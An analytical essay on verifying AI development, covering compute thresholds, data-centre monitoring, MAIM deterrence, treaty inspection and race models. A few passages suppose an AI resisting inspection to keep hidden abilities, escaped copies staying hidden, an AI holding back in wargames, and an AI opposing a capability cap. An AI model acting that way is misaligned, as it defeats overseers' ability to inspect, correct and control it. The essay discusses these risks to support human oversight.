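Developers train a language model by feeding it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, so a training run takes roughly

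*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold ten times higher.

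Like the SALT II counting rule, a compute threshold uses something people can count in place of something they cannot observe directly. The European threshold is looser because it allows exceptions. An AI developer can argue that a model above the threshold should not count, and the Commission can add a model below it. Developers also count their own compute.

### What chips and electricity reveal

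An outsider can estimate a company's training compute from its hardware. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at full speed, and training uses 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand such chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 14 megawatts, roughly as much as ten thousand American homes.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates their power from permits and satellite photographs of their cooling equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the largest sites give off so much heat that a government could not easily bury them.

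A photograph of a data centre gives an upper limit on the computing it can do, but does not show whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. This matters more as sites grow, because large sites can finish a training run quickly. A one-gigawatt site would hold about 700,000 of these chips and could reach the European threshold in ten hours, so a training run of that size could go unnoticed among a day's ordinary work.

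### Where compute misleads

Even a perfect count of training compute would not show how capable a model is. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5, the more capable model. If so, ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order. OpenAI had learned that it could improve a model with less compute by adding reasoning training after the initial training on text, and it could do this sooner with a smaller model. Epoch did not expect the decrease in compute to last.

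The Chinese company DeepSeek produced a bigger surprise in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. According to DeepSeek, the model underneath R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold, and the later training in reasoning added comparatively little. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold recalls that R1 shocked financial markets and that senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. The surprise was possible partly because people had been watching chips and data centres, while DeepSeek's developers credited better algorithms. (DeepSeek then published the model, which a government with military plans for it would not have done.)

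Any fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with an eighth of the compute. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the true fraction could be between about a third and a twenty-eighth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that much of the gain appears only at large scale and that small models have improved far more slowly, so no single rate of improvement can be used to correct a threshold.

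Developers can also strengthen a model after training it. For example, a better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without extra training compute.

Compute is still worth counting because it shows which few organisations could train the largest models, and roughly when. But like a count of silos, it measures only quantity, and Harris's 1976 concern about negotiators who limit whatever they can check also applies to compute.

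### Governments that threaten each other's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on what governments can see of each other's AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if a government seeks dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly every cognitive task), its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power, and finally fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that fear of such sabotage already restrains the great powers, or soon will.

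That fear depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time, which Hendrycks and colleagues think they would. A remote government compound for building superintelligence would be easy to see by satellite, and an intelligence agency could spy on most AI companies using only an undiscovered flaw in their phones or office chat software. Governments could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for such openness. Under the treaty, countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory. They also raise the idea, which they call speculative, that AI systems might eventually inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a destabilising model.

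Arnold doubts that governments could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. Chips and data centres are unreliable signs of it, as DeepSeek showed. A breakthrough might also come too quickly to detect and respond to. Development is spread over many laboratories and sites, especially in the United States, which stretches the agencies that have to watch them. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who can judge a rival's progress can probably steal the work too.

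He worries about mistakes in both directions. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a bid for superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model design that needed no unusual hardware. The stakes make the first mistake more likely. Let *q* be the probability that a rival is close to dominance, *L* the loss from failing to stop it, and *A* the cost of an unnecessary attack. A government that minimises its expected loss attacks when

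*q* > *A* / (*A* + *L*).

If losing the race would be a hundred times worse than attacking by mistake, a suspicion of just over 1 per cent is enough to justify an attack. Photographs of data centres cannot rule out a chance that small.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a red line the threatening side can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line, but AI's help to researchers grows gradually, so a government could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, there may be little time left to react. MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular, because a government is supposed to obtain them by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections it doesn't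 know which projects are dangerous. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes every race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and verification would improve visibility. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe the attack would have to be. They think the comparison with nuclear deterrence has misled critics, because MAIM works by stopping a project early and does not require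 the ability to retaliate after a first strike.

They are right that Arnold's problems would exist without MAIM. But a blurred red line works in their example because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. A threat can be stronger when the response is left vague, but doubt about whether the act has happened weakens it. MIRI's earlier red line leaves less of that doubt, although it would prohibit a lot of harmless computing.

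### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and the test left unmistakable evidence. American intelligence analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan towards Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filter paper. Chemists identified them as products of nuclear fission. Because these products decay at known rates, the chemists could also use their proportions to estimate when the bomb had exploded. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

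The American forecast of the first Soviet atomic test was off by about four years, but the United States detected the test within five days. An atomic explosion in the open air always produces radioactive particles, which the wind carries across borders, and no peaceful activity produces the same mixture. The Americans also had time to respond, since a single test did not give the Soviets a usable arsenal. A training run that created superintelligence might give off only heat, and in the same amount as the previous run.

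MAIM and the 1949 detection both involve states monitoring other states. People who run an AI system in their own data centre know how many chips it uses and have records of its training, so they do not have to spy on it. Arnold's objections about scattered laboratories and provocative espionage therefore mostly do not apply to them. The other two objections still apply, because the owners cannot work out what the system can do even though they know the exact compute, and the system might improve faster than they can test it.

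Counting chips doesn't show how skilled each copy of an AI system is, but it does help the owners work out how many copies can run. If eight chips can run a hundred copies at once, a data centre with 10,000 chips can run at most 125,000. Copies that escaped would need chips elsewhere, and whoever paid for the electricity might notice.

### How much inspection each side can bear

Governments could inspect each other's capabilities instead of guessing at them, but they have seldom agreed to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may show an enemy where and how to attack. If detecting cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer to stop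 arming.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and much of the Cold War. They calculate that these rivalries together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Missile submarines were an exception, because satellites could count them without revealing where they patrolled.

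States could face a severe trade-off between verifying an AI treaty and protecting their own AI work. An inspector who read enough of a laboratory's code to confirm that it was obeying the treaty might learn how to copy or sabotage the work. The confidential AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine are meant to reveal only whether a laboratory is complying.

The trade-off largely disappears when humans inspect an AI system they own. The system cannot refuse, and its owners have no wish to protect it from themselves. They can copy its parameters, rerun it and examine every calculation. Yet they learn less from this access than arms inspectors learned from much less. An inspector who looked under a missile's nose cone could count the warheads, but nobody can read a list of abilities from a model's parameters. Owners lack a way to interpret what they see, and more access would not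 give them one.

The trade-off applies again if the system can resist inspection. An AI that expected humans to find and remove its hidden abilities would have the same reason to refuse inspection as a state that feared attack. Escaped copies could refuse by staying hidden. Inspection is therefore easiest while humans are still in control, when they need deterrence least. This is a good reason to inspect as much as possible early.

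A company also faces this trade-off with outsiders, because every extra person with access to a model's parameters might leak them.

### Proposals for verification

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up a verification system early, even if it was incomplete, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted to. His conclusion applies to AI development that requires thousands of specialised chips, so cheaper methods like DeepSeek's would weaken it.

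Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method for inspecting training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would then choose some chips at random and check that their snapshots matched the declared runs. If a state secretly used 10,000 of its million chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips held an incriminating snapshot, inspectors who examined 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all million chips are, so Shavit's scheme also involves tracking chips from the factory.

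Baker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describing six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If a cheat had to defeat every layer, a failure in one would matter less. But much of the technology does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined opponent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how a country could reassure others about its use of powerful AI, still lists verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem. It also considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's instructions, but warns that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour.

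Shavit's scheme would verify how developers used their chips. It could confirm that nobody had trained a model above some limit, but not show what a permitted model can do. That requires testing the model, and outside testers depend on the developer for access.

In September 2026 several AI companies promised to give outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators from independent organisations and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Inspectors under New START had a legal right of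 access, whereas a company that has made only a voluntary promise decides what its evaluators see and can change its mind.

Evaluators who work inside a company could still see far more than most outside testers do, including unreleased models, training records and internal incidents. But the company may limit what they can tell others, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's October assessment. An auditor who checks that a company followed its own procedures learns little about a hidden ability those procedures missed.

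### When public knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Publishing everything evaluators find could also do harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model to find out when. Two states compete to develop a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The winner uses the technology and succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins both states. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus *s*.

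A state whose performance is ahead by *L* wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵐᴸ),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *L* is 0.1, the leader's chance of winning is 52 per cent when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6, and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures the hostility between them.

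When capabilities are public knowledge, states that are far apart compete less hard, but states that are almost level cut back on safety to get ahead. In a perfectly decisive race with *η* at 0.9, a leader whose capability is 0.9 or more above its rival's takes no risk. A leader ahead by only 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

If capabilities range from 0 to 3, the formulas for such a race give an average risk of disaster of 27 per cent when capabilities are public, and 13 per cent when each state knows only its own. In less decisive races, a state gains less by cutting back on safety, and making capabilities public becomes safer than keeping them private. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, which uses a narrower range of capabilities, this switch happens when *m* is about 6.

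Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up the race. Instead, the boast fed their fear of a missile gap, and they built faster. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it started the space race. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and do not test it.

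If AI progress comes mainly from using more compute with known methods, a small lead probably matters a lot and the race is decisive. If it depends on ideas that anyone might have, luck matters more and openness is safer. Hendrycks and Khoja report that two of their critics think the United States and China are probably only months apart. In the model, public knowledge is most dangerous when rivals are that close.

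Less intuitively, the race in the model is also at least as safe when states do not know even their own capability, because they cannot tell whether taking a risk would benefit them. This result is hard to apply to AI because states in the model always know exactly how safe their technology is, whereas AI developers have to find that out by testing, often with the same tests that reveal capability. The model also leaves out deterrence, since neither state can threaten the other. It therefore gives a much weaker reason to avoid testing than to be careful about who sees the results.

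### Better measurement and slower growth

Goldstein proposes measuring AI better to reduce disagreement about who would win a conflict. He suggests tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how models work internally, and wargames that include AI systems. Wargames are probably the most useful of these because they involve opponents and mistakes that have consequences, which ordinary tests leave out. But an AI system might hold back in a wargame too.

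Better measurement by humans would also not correct an AI's own misjudgement of the odds. Goldstein suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence as humans do, which would make the two sides more likely to agree, even if both made the same errors.

His other remedy, capping the growth of AI capabilities, addresses a danger that exists even when both sides know the odds. Suppose that humans and an AI divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 later. A war today would settle who gets both and destroy a fifth of each. If humans have a 0.9 chance of winning now, war is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If everyone knows that their chance will later fall to 0.1, the AI will then leave them no more than 0.28 of the second prize. Even if it gives up all of the first, humans get at most 1.28 from peace, so they do better by attacking now.

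A cap could remove that incentive. If it kept the humans' later chance of winning at 0.5, the AI would have to leave them up to 0.6 of the second prize, and peace could be worth as much as 1.6 to them. In this example, any cap that keeps their chance at 0.3 or above makes a peaceful settlement possible. Goldstein also cites Fearon's argument that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift in power, so limiting the speed of improvement could help even without a fixed ceiling. He would rule out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because it could produce the largest and fastest shifts.

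Another, simpler reason to slow growth is that developers need time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems will not be catastrophic, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues. Slower growth would also give testers time to finish measuring one model before a stronger one replaced it.

It is hard to get every country to keep to the cap. Those who think countries must race hold that each does better by breaking it, whatever the others do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing increases the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that one country's restraint can make others less likely to race. A government that believed them would still want to check that its rivals were complying.

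An AI system might object to the cap as well, because greater abilities would help it reach its goals. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since giving the system even a limited right to improve itself would give it some additional power.

A cap also has to limit something that people can measure. Regulators cannot yet measure capability reliably, so in practice they would probably cap compute. But as algorithms improved, a developer that stayed at the limit would still produce stronger models. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would have to measure what the models could do to know how far to lower it.
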